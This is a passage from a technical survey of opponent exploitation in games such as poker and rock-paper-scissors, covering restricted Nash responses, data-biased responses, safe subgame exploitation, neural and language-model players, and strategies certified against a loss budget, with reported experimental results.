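The program could describe the opponent perfectly by giving all three equal weight. But A fits the data slightly better than C, and this advantage multiplies with every round. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each move, A is over 600 times as probable as C, so the program gives almost all the probability to an opponent that rarely plays rock. The best response to A is to play scissors every round. This wins nothing extra against a uniform opponent, and any opponent can beat it by switching to rock.

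Ganzfried's own method searches all possible strategies for the most probable one, given the prior and all the observations. Any local maximum is also the global maximum, so a program can find the answer by repeatedly improving its estimate. The model converges to the opponent's true strategy if the opponent plays a fixed strategy that the prior allows for, different strategies lead to different observations, and every situation being modelled keeps coming up. An exploiter can easily break the last condition, since its most profitable replies may steer play away from situations it knows little about.

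To test the method, Ganzfried generated 100 random opponents for Kuhn's game and had each program play 3,000 hands as the first player against each opponent. By the end, the new method was earning 0.573 units a hand, just short of the 0.576 that a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would earn. Three sampling methods earned between 0.537 and 0.557. The best equilibrium strategy, which Ganzfried picked with hindsight for each opponent, earned 0.173.

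Lack of convergence therefore reduced the older methods' winnings by at most 0.04 units a hand, while ignoring the opponent reduced winnings by 0.40. Since the game is worth −1/18 to the first player, equilibrium play captured only about 36% of the gain available from exploitation. However, these opponents were unusually easy to exploit, because they never adapted and chose their strategies at random, which led to blunders that few people would make.

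### The best-response tournament

Johanson and colleagues tested the effect of modelling the wrong opponent. They computed counter-strategies to seven limit hold'em programs and played each counter-strategy against all seven and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium program. Two of the seven, A60 and A80, were failed attempts at exploitative programs and were highly exploitable themselves. The table gives winnings in mbb/h.

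| Target program | Won by its counter-strategy | Won by CFR5 | Counter-strategy's worst result against another program | Counter-strategy's average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 93 | −701 | −142 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 41 | −557 | −148 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 123 | −97 | −14 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 36 | −231 | −129 |
| S1399 | 118 | 68 | −109 | −11 |
| S1239 | 106 | 70 | −89 | 3 |
| S2298 | 33 | 17 | −50 | 2 |

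Every counter-strategy won more from its target than CFR5 did. The one for A60 won 2,170 mbb/h, almost three times what a player would lose by folding every hand. The method also found new weaknesses in better programs. PsOpti4 had been sold commercially as a poker opponent, and no one had previously won more than 75 mbb/h from it.

Against opponents they were not designed to exploit, the counter-strategies lost 42 of their 49 pairings. Even A60, a very weak player, beat all six counter-strategies designed for other opponents. CFR5 lost none of its pairings and had the best average, 56 mbb/h. The counter-strategy for A60 averaged −142 mbb/h, even including its very large win over A60.

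This brittleness arises because a best response picks the most profitable action in each situation, however small the margin, and ignores what would happen if the model were wrong. In Kuhn's game, the best response with a 2 switches from always folding to always calling as the opponent's rate of bluffing passes one in three, so a small error in the estimated rate can reverse the player's decision. A best response also treats gaps in the data as weaknesses in the opponent. If the model assumes a call where it has no observations, for example, the counter-strategy won't bluff there, even if the real opponent would fold.

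Even a nearly correct model of the opponent can lose most of its value. The programs S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and abstraction, and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. Against S1239, the counter-strategy built for S1239 won 106 mbb/h, the one built for S1399 won 75, and CFR5, which used no opponent model, won 70.

An exploiter can be less certain of whom it is facing when the target is weaker. Suppose the opponent is either the modelled program or CFR5. By the tournament's figures, the counter-strategy for A60 earns more than equilibrium play if the chance of facing A60 is above 23%. For PsOpti4, the chance must be above 68%, because there is less to win. Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a compromise between the counter-strategy and equilibrium play. It assumes that the opponent follows the model only part of the time.

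### Networks that learn from past hands

Newer programs use a neural network trained on games against many different opponents. The network learns to recognise a style of play and respond to it within a match, so the program does not have to build an explicit model of the opponent and then compute a reply.

At each decision, Caen and colleagues' StratFormer receives the visible state of the hand and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far in five kinds of situation. One part of the network predicts the opponent's next action and another chooses the program's own. In the first stage of training, the program learns to predict the opponent's actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. In the second, it learns best responses to a range of artificial opponents. Training also pulls its play towards equilibrium, weakly against very exploitable opponents and more strongly against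 good ones.

Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer at Leduc hold'em against twelve opponents that were not used in training. The opponents played six styles, each in a mild and a strong version. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often (strong) | 1.26 | +0.821 |
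| Plays too many hands aggressively (strong) | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Calls too often (strong) | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Raises far too often (mild) | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Too passive (strong) | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Calls too often (mild) | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Too passive (mild) | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | −0.050 |

The average gain across the twelve opponents was 0.106, but it falls to about 0.04 without the weakest one. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of them. Its largest shortfall was against the mild version of the opponent that calls too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds.

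The choice of opponents also favoured exploitation. Caen and colleagues created them by changing an equilibrium strategy only where it randomises between actions, so the opponents' only mistakes were playing those actions at the wrong frequencies. Equilibrium play could do no better than break even against such mistakes. People also make mistakes that lose to any sound strategy, so equilibrium play would earn more against them and exploitation's advantage would be smaller.

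In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave their network the raw record of earlier hands instead of summary rates. One part of the network condenses each completed hand into a list of numbers, and another looks for patterns across those lists. They trained the program against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and weak hand-written players, such as one that raises 95% of the time and one that always calls.

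Murgoci and colleagues tested the trained program with and without access to the record to find out how much the record helped. The figures are in big blinds per hand against the weak players.

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Without past hands |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
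| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

About half of the winnings at Leduc therefore came from adapting during the match. Hiding the record from a program that trained with it could exaggerate the difference, but a program that trained with neither the record nor the weak players also earned only about 0.5 against the training opponents. The similar results against new opponents suggest that the network learned to recognise general styles of play. However, most of these opponents were caricatures with fixed strategies. The figures are also total winnings, so they can't be compared with StratFormer's gains over equilibrium play.

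Both teams tested their system's safety by playing it against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even at Leduc, and StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds a hand worse than equilibrium play. These results give only a lower bound on exploitability. StratFormer's exploitability is at least about 0.05 big blinds a hand, but an opponent who set out to attack it might win far more.

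### Language models at the poker table

Language models can read a record of past hands without special training, which makes poker a natural test of whether they adapt. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. They instructed each model to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. The models played in batches of 100 hands and could read the full history of the current batch, including both players' cards in every earlier hand. Each pair replayed every batch with the seats and cards swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

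The table gives each model's winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. It also shows how often the model re-raised from the big blind when the other player opened with a raise.

| Model | Winnings (bb/100) | Re-raised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 35% |
| o3 | 29.7 | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5.5 | 16% |
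| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 18% |

GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost more than 75 bb/100, which is what a player would lose by folding every hand. With so many hands, luck cannot explain differences of this size.

The results are much weaker evidence about adaptation. A model can win because it adjusts to its opponent or because it plays better poker from the first hand, and total winnings do not separate the two. Grok 4, for example, had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings but finished third overall because it won very large amounts from weak opponents. It may have recognised their weaknesses, or it may have played the same aggressive style against everyone, which some opponents could not handle. The models also played in different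 styles despite their shared instruction, with re-raising rates ranging from 6% to 57%. Some must have been far from equilibrium, whether by mistake or in order to exploit their opponents.

Comparing the early and late hands in each batch would be more informative, and so would repeating the contest with the history hidden, as it was in Murgoci and colleagues' test. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have published the complete game records, so other researchers could make the first comparison. The winnings do not measure exploitability either, and all ten models date from February 2026 or earlier.

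*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested memory more directly, but with far fewer games. Seven models played 50 short tournaments at one table, 1,000 hands in all, and kept their own notes during each. A separate experiment gave three models notes from an earlier session and compared their results with those from a blank start. With the notes, GPT-5.4 won about 115 more chips per session, Kimi K2 won 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 won 43 fewer. Each comparison used only ten pairs of sessions, and chance could explain all three differences. The games also identified opponents only by aliases, so notes on a particular player may have been of little use in a later session.

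Reading opponents well did not guarantee winning, either. Grok 4 scored highest on this skill, but Claude Opus 4.6 won more than four times as many chips. Singla and colleagues calculated Grok 4's score partly from other language models' ratings of its written reasoning.

### Predictable people and predictable algorithms

Some opponents play in such regular patterns that a player can exploit them with very little information. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies a player who can see the opponent's moves but does not know the rules of the game and never learns who won a round. The opponent knows the rules but follows a biased strategy. The game is assumed to be symmetric and zero-sum, and every action beats at least one other action and loses to at least one.

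The simplest such opponent always plays the action that would have beaten the exploiter's last move. The exploiter can learn what beats each action by playing each one once and noting the opponent's next move. In rock-paper-scissors this takes four rounds. From the fifth round on, the exploiter can predict every move and play the action that beats it, so the exploiter always wins.

Another opponent commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event is due because it has not happened for a while, and so plays to beat the action that the exploiter has used least. After a short learning phase, the exploiter stops playing rock. Rock then always looks overdue, so the opponent keeps playing paper and the exploiter wins every round with scissors. Blum and Dutz give similar methods for opponents who repeat winning moves and abandon losing ones, and for those who choose either the move that would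 have done best so far or the move that has earned them the highest average payoff.

These opponents are deterministic models, whereas people follow such habits only some of the time. Blum and Dutz cite an experiment in which people playing rock-paper-scissors tended to repeat a move after winning and change it after losing. An exploiter could profit from this tendency but could not win nearly every round.

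Learning algorithms can be predictable even when they randomise. In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis consider a planner who knows exactly how its opponent learns. The opponent uses multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ηR), where R is the total reward the action would have earned so far and η sets the speed of learning.

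In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, the planner can profit from a cycle of three moves:

1. The learner starts with equal probabilities, so the planner plays rock and averages 0. Paper would have won, so the learner raises its probability of paper to 37% and lowers scissors to 30%.
2. The planner plays scissors, which beats paper, and averages 0.035. The learner now favours rock.
3. The planner plays paper, which beats rock, and averages 0.067. All three totals are now equal again, so the learner returns to equal probabilities.

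The planner can repeat this forever and win about 0.034 a round, although the value of the game is 0. Assos and colleagues prove that in a broad class of zero-sum games, a planner can steadily gain more than the game value, by an amount per round roughly proportional to η. If the learner adjusted continuously instead of once a round, the planner's total gain above the game value could never exceed ln(m)/η, where m is the number of actions the learner has.

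Against a slower learner, with η = 0.01, the same cycle earns only 0.003 a round. Designers usually choose a smaller η for longer games, so the planner's average profit shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. A planner can therefore exploit a well-designed learner, but mostly in short interactions, at least in zero-sum games.

In general-sum games the planner can sometimes keep a large advantage indefinitely, but finding the best plan may be impractical. Assos and colleagues study a learner that always best-responds to the planner's past moves. They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best plan in every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof shows only that it is hard to distinguish a perfect score from one that is one point lower, so a slightly worse plan might still be easy to find.

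A program that models its opponents is also a learner, so an opponent who knows its method can plan against it in the same way. Ganzfried and Sandholm discuss this as the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, and the player who folds for an hour to look weak is one example. The simplest modeller, which counts moves in rock-paper-scissors and plays the best response, is especially vulnerable. An opponent can keep the same counts, work out the program's next move and beat it every round. The program's rule, which is to choose the move that would have done best so far, is one of the biased strategies on Blum and Dutz's list.

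## Exploiting an opponent within a fixed loss budget

A player who doubts an opponent model can decide in advance how much to risk on it. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. An ε-safe best response is the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the model. This is whichever equilibrium strategy earns the most when ε = 0, and an unrestricted best response when ε is large enough.

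### Two ways to spend the same budget

Against the rock-heavy opponent from earlier, who plays rock half the time, always playing paper gains 0.25 a round but has an exploitability of 1. The simplest way to reduce the risk is to play paper with probability ε each round and a uniformly random move otherwise. This reduces the gain to 0.25ε and the exploitability to ε. For ε = 0.1, the player plays rock 30% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 30%, and gains 0.025 a round.

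A better method is to leave rock at one third and move ε of probability from scissors to paper. Scissors averages −0.25 against this opponent and paper averages 0.25, so the move gains 0.5ε. To find the exposure, consider each move that an opponent might switch to:

- Against constant scissors, the player wins with rock and loses with paper, for an average of 1/3 − (1/3 + ε) = −ε.
- Against constant paper, the player wins with scissors and loses with rock, for an average of (1/3 − ε) − 1/3 = −ε.
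- Against constant rock, the player wins with paper and loses with scissors, for an average of (1/3 + ε) − (1/3 − ε) = 2ε.

The worst case is still a loss of ε, as with the coin toss, but for ε = 0.1 the player now gains 0.05 a round instead of 0.025. The coin toss leaves part of the loss budget unused because the player can lose ε to an opponent who switches to scissors but nothing to one who switches to paper.

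No other strategy with this exposure gains more. The gain against the rock-heavy opponent is 0.25 times the amount by which the player's probability of paper exceeds that of scissors. To lose at most ε to constant scissors, the player can play paper at most ε more often than rock, and to lose at most ε to constant paper, the player can play rock at most ε more often than scissors. The probability of paper can therefore exceed that of scissors by at most 2ε, which limits the gain to 0.5ε.

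At ε = 1/3 the player no longer plays scissors, so playing paper more often means playing rock less often. Rock already breaks even, so each further unit of exposure adds only 0.125 to the gain, a quarter of the earlier rate.

### Restricted Nash responses

Poker has far too many situations to work out a safe best response by hand, and McCracken and Bowling's method was practical only for games as small as rock-paper-scissors. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response, which existing equilibrium solvers could compute for much larger games. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model of its play with probability p and otherwise plays freely.

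The modified game starts with a hidden chance event that selects one of two copies of the original game. In one copy the opponent's actions always follow the model, and in the other the opponent can do anything. The player cannot tell the copies apart, so it must use the same strategy in both. CFR can solve this game in the usual way. On each iteration, the free opponent shifts towards the actions that hurt the player most, while the modelled opponent never changes. The player updates its regrets against both, weighted by p and 1 − p. Johanson and colleagues computed each solution in less than a day on an ordinary processor for an abstraction of limit hold'em with about 6.45 billion game states.

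Every restricted Nash response has the highest exploitation gain against the opponent model of any strategy with the same exploitability. To show this, let G(s) be the exploitation gain of strategy s against the model, E(s) its exploitability, and v the game value.

1. In the copy with the modelled opponent, s earns v + G(s).
2. In the other copy, the opponent makes the most damaging reply, so s earns v − E(s).
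3. On average, s therefore earns v + pG(s) − (1 − p)E(s). The restricted Nash response is a strategy that makes this as large as possible.
4. Suppose another strategy had the same exploitability or less, but a larger gain. For any p above zero, its average in step 3 would be higher, which contradicts the choice of s.

The same expression also limits the exposure. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability and never earns less than v, so the restricted Nash response must also average at least v in the modified game. Its pG(s) must then be at least (1 − p)E(s), which means

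E(s) ≤ G(s) × p / (1 − p)

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out this bound in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. With p = 0.5, for example, a strategy's exploitability can never exceed its gain against the model.

However, a designer chooses p rather than ε. Against the rock-heavy player, the restricted Nash response is uniform play for any p below 2/3, two thirds paper and one third rock for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above that. A budget of ε = 0.1 corresponds only to p = 2/3, where the first two strategies tie because the extra gain and the extra risk cancel out. In poker, the steps between strategies are much smaller, so designers can try several values of p and keep the one with exploitability closest to the budget.

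### The 2007 results with limited exposure

Johanson and colleagues repeated their tournament of counter-strategies, choosing p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/h in the abstract game. The table gives winnings in mbb/h. The other programs in the last column include CFR5, the near-equilibrium program.

| Target program | Won by the unrestricted response | Won by the restricted response | Won by CFR5 | Restricted response's worst result against another program |
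|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −45 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −29 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −28 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −23 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −24 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −20 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | −11 |

The restricted response to A60 won 582 mbb/h, about a quarter of what the unrestricted response won but six times as much as CFR5 did. The restriction reduced winnings only slightly against the four strongest targets, except PsOpti4. The restricted response to S1239 won slightly more than the unrestricted one. This is possible because both versions were designed to beat an approximate model of S1239 in an abstract game, but the matches were against the real program in the full game.

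The restricted responses lost 12 of 49 pairings against programs they were not designed for, compared with 42 for the unrestricted ones. Seven of the 12 losses were to CFR5, and none was larger than 45 mbb/h. The restricted responses also kept most of their value when the opponent model was nearly correct. The response built for S1399 won 105 mbb/h from the similar program S1239, only 6 less than the response built for S1239. Without the restriction, the same substitution reduced winnings by 31 mbb/h.

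The response to A60 was designed to limit losses if the model was wrong, but it still lost to four of the seven other programs, and only its loss to PsOpti4 was small enough to be luck. It averaged about 7 mbb/h across all seven, while CFR5 averaged 51. A player who was unlikely to meet A60 would have done better with equilibrium play.

Johanson and colleagues also tested the responses in an adaptive player, which chose among four of them during a 1,000-hand match based on its results so far. It won more than CFR5 did against two competition programs that had not been used in its design. A similar player with four unrestricted responses did poorly against both.

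The limit of 100 mbb/h applied only within the abstract game. Programs for limit hold'em that were nearly unexploitable in their own abstractions have proved exploitable for hundreds of mbb/h in the full game, so these responses could probably lose more than 100 mbb/h there.

### Trusting the model only where there are data

If the opponent model is correct, no equally exploitable strategy wins more against that opponent than a restricted Nash response. In practice the model is built from a limited number of hands, and *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) found that this caused serious problems. The test opponent was an overly aggressive limit hold'em program with an exploitability of 28 mbb/g in the abstract game. As p rose, the responses won more from the model but less from the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the responses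 both more exploitable and less profitable.

The source of the hands mattered too. A million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random produced a useful model, but a million hands of the program playing itself produced a useless one. In self-play the program never reached many of the situations that a counter-strategy could lead it into, so the model defaulted to a call in those situations.

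The difficulty is that a single value of p expresses the same confidence in the model everywhere. A program may see its opponent's first decision thousands of times, and a particular decision in the last betting round once or never. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response therefore sets a separate probability for each information set, based on the number of times n that the opponent has acted there. In the modified game, the opponent's strategy at information set I is

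P(I) × model + (1 − P(I)) × free choice

If n is zero, P(I) is zero as well, so the response prepares for the worst in any situation that the data do not cover. Johanson and Bowling tried several rules for the other cases, each with an adjustable maximum P_max:

| Rule | P(I) after 3 observations | P(I) after 30 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidence after 1 observation | P_max | P_max |
| Full confidence after 10 observations | 0 | P_max |
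| Confidence rising steadily up to 10 observations | 0.3 P_max | P_max |
| P_max × n / (1 + n) | 0.75 P_max | 0.97 P_max |

The rule that required only one observation still performed worse against the real program as P_max increased, so gaps in the data were only part of the problem. Frequencies based on a handful of observations were also misleading. The other three rules avoided this decline even with P_max = 1. Johanson and Bowling tested the steadily rising rule further and found that with only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, it gained very little but also took on very little extra risk as long as P_max was below 1. It could also make some use of self-play data.

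The last rule in the table has a Bayesian interpretation. Ganzfried and Sandholm's model of an opponent combines n real observations with N imaginary ones that follow the equilibrium. If P(I) = n/(s + n), a data-biased response also combines n real observations with s imaginary ones, but the imaginary ones follow whatever strategy would hurt the player most. Johanson and Bowling prove that the result is the best strategy for a player who must prepare for every prior worth up to s observations.

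Such a response takes too long to compute between hands, so Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, prepared several before play. They built data-biased responses to entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, each with an exploitability of about 100 mbb/h in its own abstract game, and selected four that complemented each other. During a match, their program used every hand to estimate how much each of the four would have won, and gave more weight to those with higher estimates. A mix of strategies is no more exploitable than the most exploitable strategy in it, so the program could adapt without exceeding the original limit.

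Bard and colleagues then played this program against the entrants from 2011, none of which had contributed data. It averaged 317 mbb/h across the field, enough to have won the event that rewarded total winnings, where the actual winner, Calamari, averaged 277. With a larger set of responses, the program averaged only 290, apparently because it needed more hands to find the right one.

### Adjusting the strategy during a hand

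Subgame solving offers another way to respond to a changing model, because the program recomputes only the part of the game that it has reached. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, call their version safe exploitation search. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program calculates a margin, the amount by which a new strategy reduces what the opponent could earn compared with the blueprint. It then maximises

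α × (average margin) + (1 − α) × (smallest margin)

where the average uses the estimated probability of each hand. A high α favours exploitation, and a low α favours safety.

In Brown and Sandholm's coin game, for example, player 1 sees the coin and either sells it or plays on, in which case player 2 guesses the side. Suppose player 2 estimates that the coin is heads 60% of the time when player 1 plays on. Under player 2's blueprint, playing on is worth $0 to player 1 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If player 2 instead guesses heads with probability q and tails otherwise, playing on is worth 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. Subtracting these values from the blueprint values gives margins of 2q − 1 for heads and 1.5 − 2q for tails.

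The smaller of the two margins is largest at q = 0.625, where both equal 0.25. The average margin is 0.6(2q − 1) + 0.4(1.5 − 2q) = 0.4q, which is largest at q = 1. Safe exploitation search guesses heads 62.5% of the time if α is below 5/6, and all of the time if α is above it.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, replace this weighting with a fixed rule. Their method, OX-Search, maximises the average margin but does not allow any margin to be negative. In the coin game this limits q to between 0.5 and 0.75, so player 2 guesses heads 75% of the time.

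| Player 2's strategy | Guesses heads | Average result per guess if the estimate is right | Most that player 1 can win per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25% | −$0.10 | $0 |
| Blueprint | 50% (and sometimes forfeits) | −$0.20 | $0.50 |
| Safe exploitation search, α below 5/6 | 62.5% | $0.05 | $0.375 |
| OX-Search | 75% | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Safe exploitation search, α above 5/6 | 100% | $0.20 | $0.75 |

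OX-Search takes as much profit as it can without becoming more exploitable than the blueprint. Ge and colleagues call a method adaptation-safe if it stays within this limit for any blueprint. They argue that the usual standard, which compares a strategy with an exact equilibrium, is too strict for large games because nobody can compute the equilibrium. A player who already accepts the blueprint's weaknesses can switch to a more profitable strategy that is equally exploitable without increasing the worst-case loss.

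One example is a rock-paper-scissors player whose blueprint strategy plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. This strategy has an exploitability of 0.25 and loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, is equally exploitable but wins an average of 0.25 a round against the same opponent.

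However, adaptation safety limits a method's exploitability only relative to its blueprint. If the blueprint were one of the no-limit poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, an adaptation-safe method could still lose four times as much as a player who folds every hand. The standard makes more sense when the blueprint's exploitability is known to be small. In tests on two smaller poker games, OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint even when Ge and colleagues introduced large errors into the opponent model.

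Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that using less of the opponent model can make a program more robust. They gave the same slightly inaccurate model to safe exploitation search and to a version of the restricted Nash response adapted for subgame solving. At the settings that favoured exploitation most, the restricted response was about 18 times as exploitable as safe exploitation search. It also lost heavily to the opponents it was meant to exploit, while safe exploitation search still won a little against them.

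This robustness limits how much safe exploitation search can gain, because the search uses the model only to estimate which hands the opponent is likely to hold and assumes perfect play from then on. Milec and colleagues found that in Leduc hold'em it gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy. They also note that it can't exploit anyone in a game without hidden information, where there are no hidden hands to estimate. OX-Search does not use predictions of the opponent's later actions either.

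### Mistakes beyond the search horizon

Milec and colleagues designed depth-limited restricted response to use more of the opponent model while still searching only part of the game at a time. The method solves the modified game a few moves ahead, fixes the player's strategy for those moves, and then continues from the next point. In Leduc hold'em with p = 0.5, its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain, although the bound allows the two to be equal.

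Safe subgame solving normally protects against a wrong estimate by letting the opponent decline to enter the subgame. Milec and colleagues found that this fails here because the program deliberately accepts some extra exploitability and must measure it accurately. In a small example where the true worst-case payoff was −3, one standard technique gave −3.5 and another gave −2. Underestimating the payoff makes the program too cautious, and overestimating it lets the program exceed its loss limit. Their solution includes the whole path from the start of the game in every calculation. The amount of computation grows with each move, so the method suits poker but not long games such as Stratego.

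The program also assumed perfect play beyond its search horizon, so it missed any mistakes the opponent would make later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny version of Battleships, where each player hides one ship on a four-square board. The opponent always shoots at the top left square last, so a player who hides the ship there is certain to win. When the depth-limited method looked one or two opposing moves ahead, it averaged only the game value of 0.25, because it assumed the opponent would shoot sensibly afterwards. It found the winning square only when it looked three moves ahead.

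When the search reaches its horizon, the new method lets each player choose from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game. In the copy of the game where the opponent must follow the model, the model replaces the opponent's list. The search can then account for every mistake the model predicts, however late it comes. In Battleships, the method won every game even when looking only one move ahead. In Leduc, it won 2.3 chips a hand from an opponent who was passive in the first betting round and aggressive in the second, compared with 1 chip for the older method. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, its advantage was much smaller, at 2.54 chips a hand to 2.48.

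The short lists weaken the safety guarantee. Milec and colleagues prove that their method finds a true restricted Nash response if the lists contain every strategy that could be worth playing. Even Battleships on a 25-square board would require about 10²⁵ strategies. In the Leduc test, the player's list had only two strategies, and the method could not produce an unexploitable strategy at any setting of p.

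### Checking a strategy before playing it

All these methods try to ensure safety through how they construct a strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) proposed measuring the exploitability of each finished strategy and playing it only if the result is within the budget. Its method, CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), starts with equilibrium play and repeats three steps at intervals during a match.

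**Detection.** The program groups similar situations together, such as those in which the opponent holds a pair and faces a bet. It counts the opponent's actions in each group, estimating any hidden cards from the possible holdings, and calculates a range that should contain the true frequency of each action. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if a program keeps checking them until something looks significant. Li and Huang therefore use confidence sequences, which are wider but remain valid however often the program checks. Against an opponent whose strategy doesn't change, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%, under simplifying assumptions about how the program estimates hidden cards.

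The program accepts a deviation as real only if the entire range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose the equilibrium raises 20% of the time in some group of situations, and the opponent has raised in 60 out of 100 cases. Li and Huang's formula gives a range of about 37% to 83%. Since 37% is more than 10 points above 20%, the program accepts the deviation. It then uses the smallest deviation in the range, modeling the opponent as raising 17 points more often than the equilibrium. It assumes equilibrium play wherever it has not confirmed a deviation.

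The program computes a response to this cautious model by solving a restricted game. As in a data-biased response, the opponent follows the model with probability p at each information set, but here p is the same at all of them. The program chooses p from seven values between 0 and 0.9 and can raise it by at most two steps at a time.

Before playing the new strategy, the program searches the entire original game for the opponent's most damaging reply. If that reply would cause a loss above the budget, the program discards the new strategy and either tries a lower p or keeps the previously approved one.

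The guarantee follows from the last step. In a zero-sum game, a player whose strategy has a measured exploitability of B can expect to lose at most B relative to their game value, whatever the opponent does. Since the program never plays a strategy with B above the budget, its expected loss per hand stays within the budget. This holds even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it, because the check does not use the opponent model. A bad model can reduce the program's profit but can't push its expected loss over the budget. Bad luck can still make actual losses larger than expected, and an opponent could win the full budget, on average, in every hand.

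### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR in Leduc with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. They created 24 opponents by altering an equilibrium strategy. Twelve made one or two clear blunders, such as folding the best possible hand, and the other twelve deviated slightly in many situations. Each match lasted 800 hands, with ten matches per opponent. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match and the highest exploitability of any strategy that each method played, both in chips per hand.

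| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not measured |
| Constant p of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays an equilibrium strategy until it suspects a weakness in its opponent. It then tests an exploitative response in a tenth of hands, and switches to it completely only if the winnings from those hands prove that it is profitable. CS-RNR gained about six times as much as this rule and lost money to no opponent. The all-or-nothing rule lost money to three opponents because it often kept losing money on tests without ever establishing whether the response was profitable.

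Tossing a coin between a best response and equilibrium play gained slightly more than CS-RNR but required almost 14 times the loss budget. The same kind of mixture was also wasteful in rock-paper-scissors, but the difference is much larger here. Li and Huang explain that a best response to a nearly perfect opponent exploits tiny differences in ways that make it highly exploitable itself, and the mixture retains half of that weakness. With the same model and the same p of 0.5, CS-RNR's restricted solve kept exploitability to about 0.15.

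Keeping p at 0.5 throughout gained almost as much as CS-RNR and happened to stay within the budget. With CS-RNR, however, designers do not have to find a suitable p in advance. On a smaller set of opponents, a constant p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, well over the limit. CS-RNR captured only about 18% of the gain available to a player with perfect knowledge, partly because of its budget and partly because it had to identify each opponent's weaknesses during the match.

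### The bait-and-punish test

Li and Huang also built an opponent that deviated strongly from equilibrium as bait and switched to a best response once CS-RNR had changed its strategy. With the budget, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the hardest match. Without a budget, the same detector led to a loss of 1.25 chips a hand, and the expected loss in some hands reached 3.24.

Another opponent knew the program's strategy throughout and always played the best response to it. CS-RNR's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063, exactly the exploitability it had measured beforehand, while the version without a budget lost an average of 1.79. Across Leduc and two other small games, Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands and found no expected loss that exceeded the measured limit by more than a small allowance for rounding in the solver. Since the limit follows from a proof, these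 checks mainly confirm that the software works.

### How little 800 hands can confirm

CS-RNR is conservative, so it is slow to detect subtle weaknesses. In 800 hands of Leduc, it recorded between 40 and 155 actions in each group of situations. After 100 observations, the range extends about 23 percentage points either side of the observed frequency. With the 10-point margin added, the program can confirm only differences of more than 33 points. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a rise from 10% to 28% would take about 1,000 observations.

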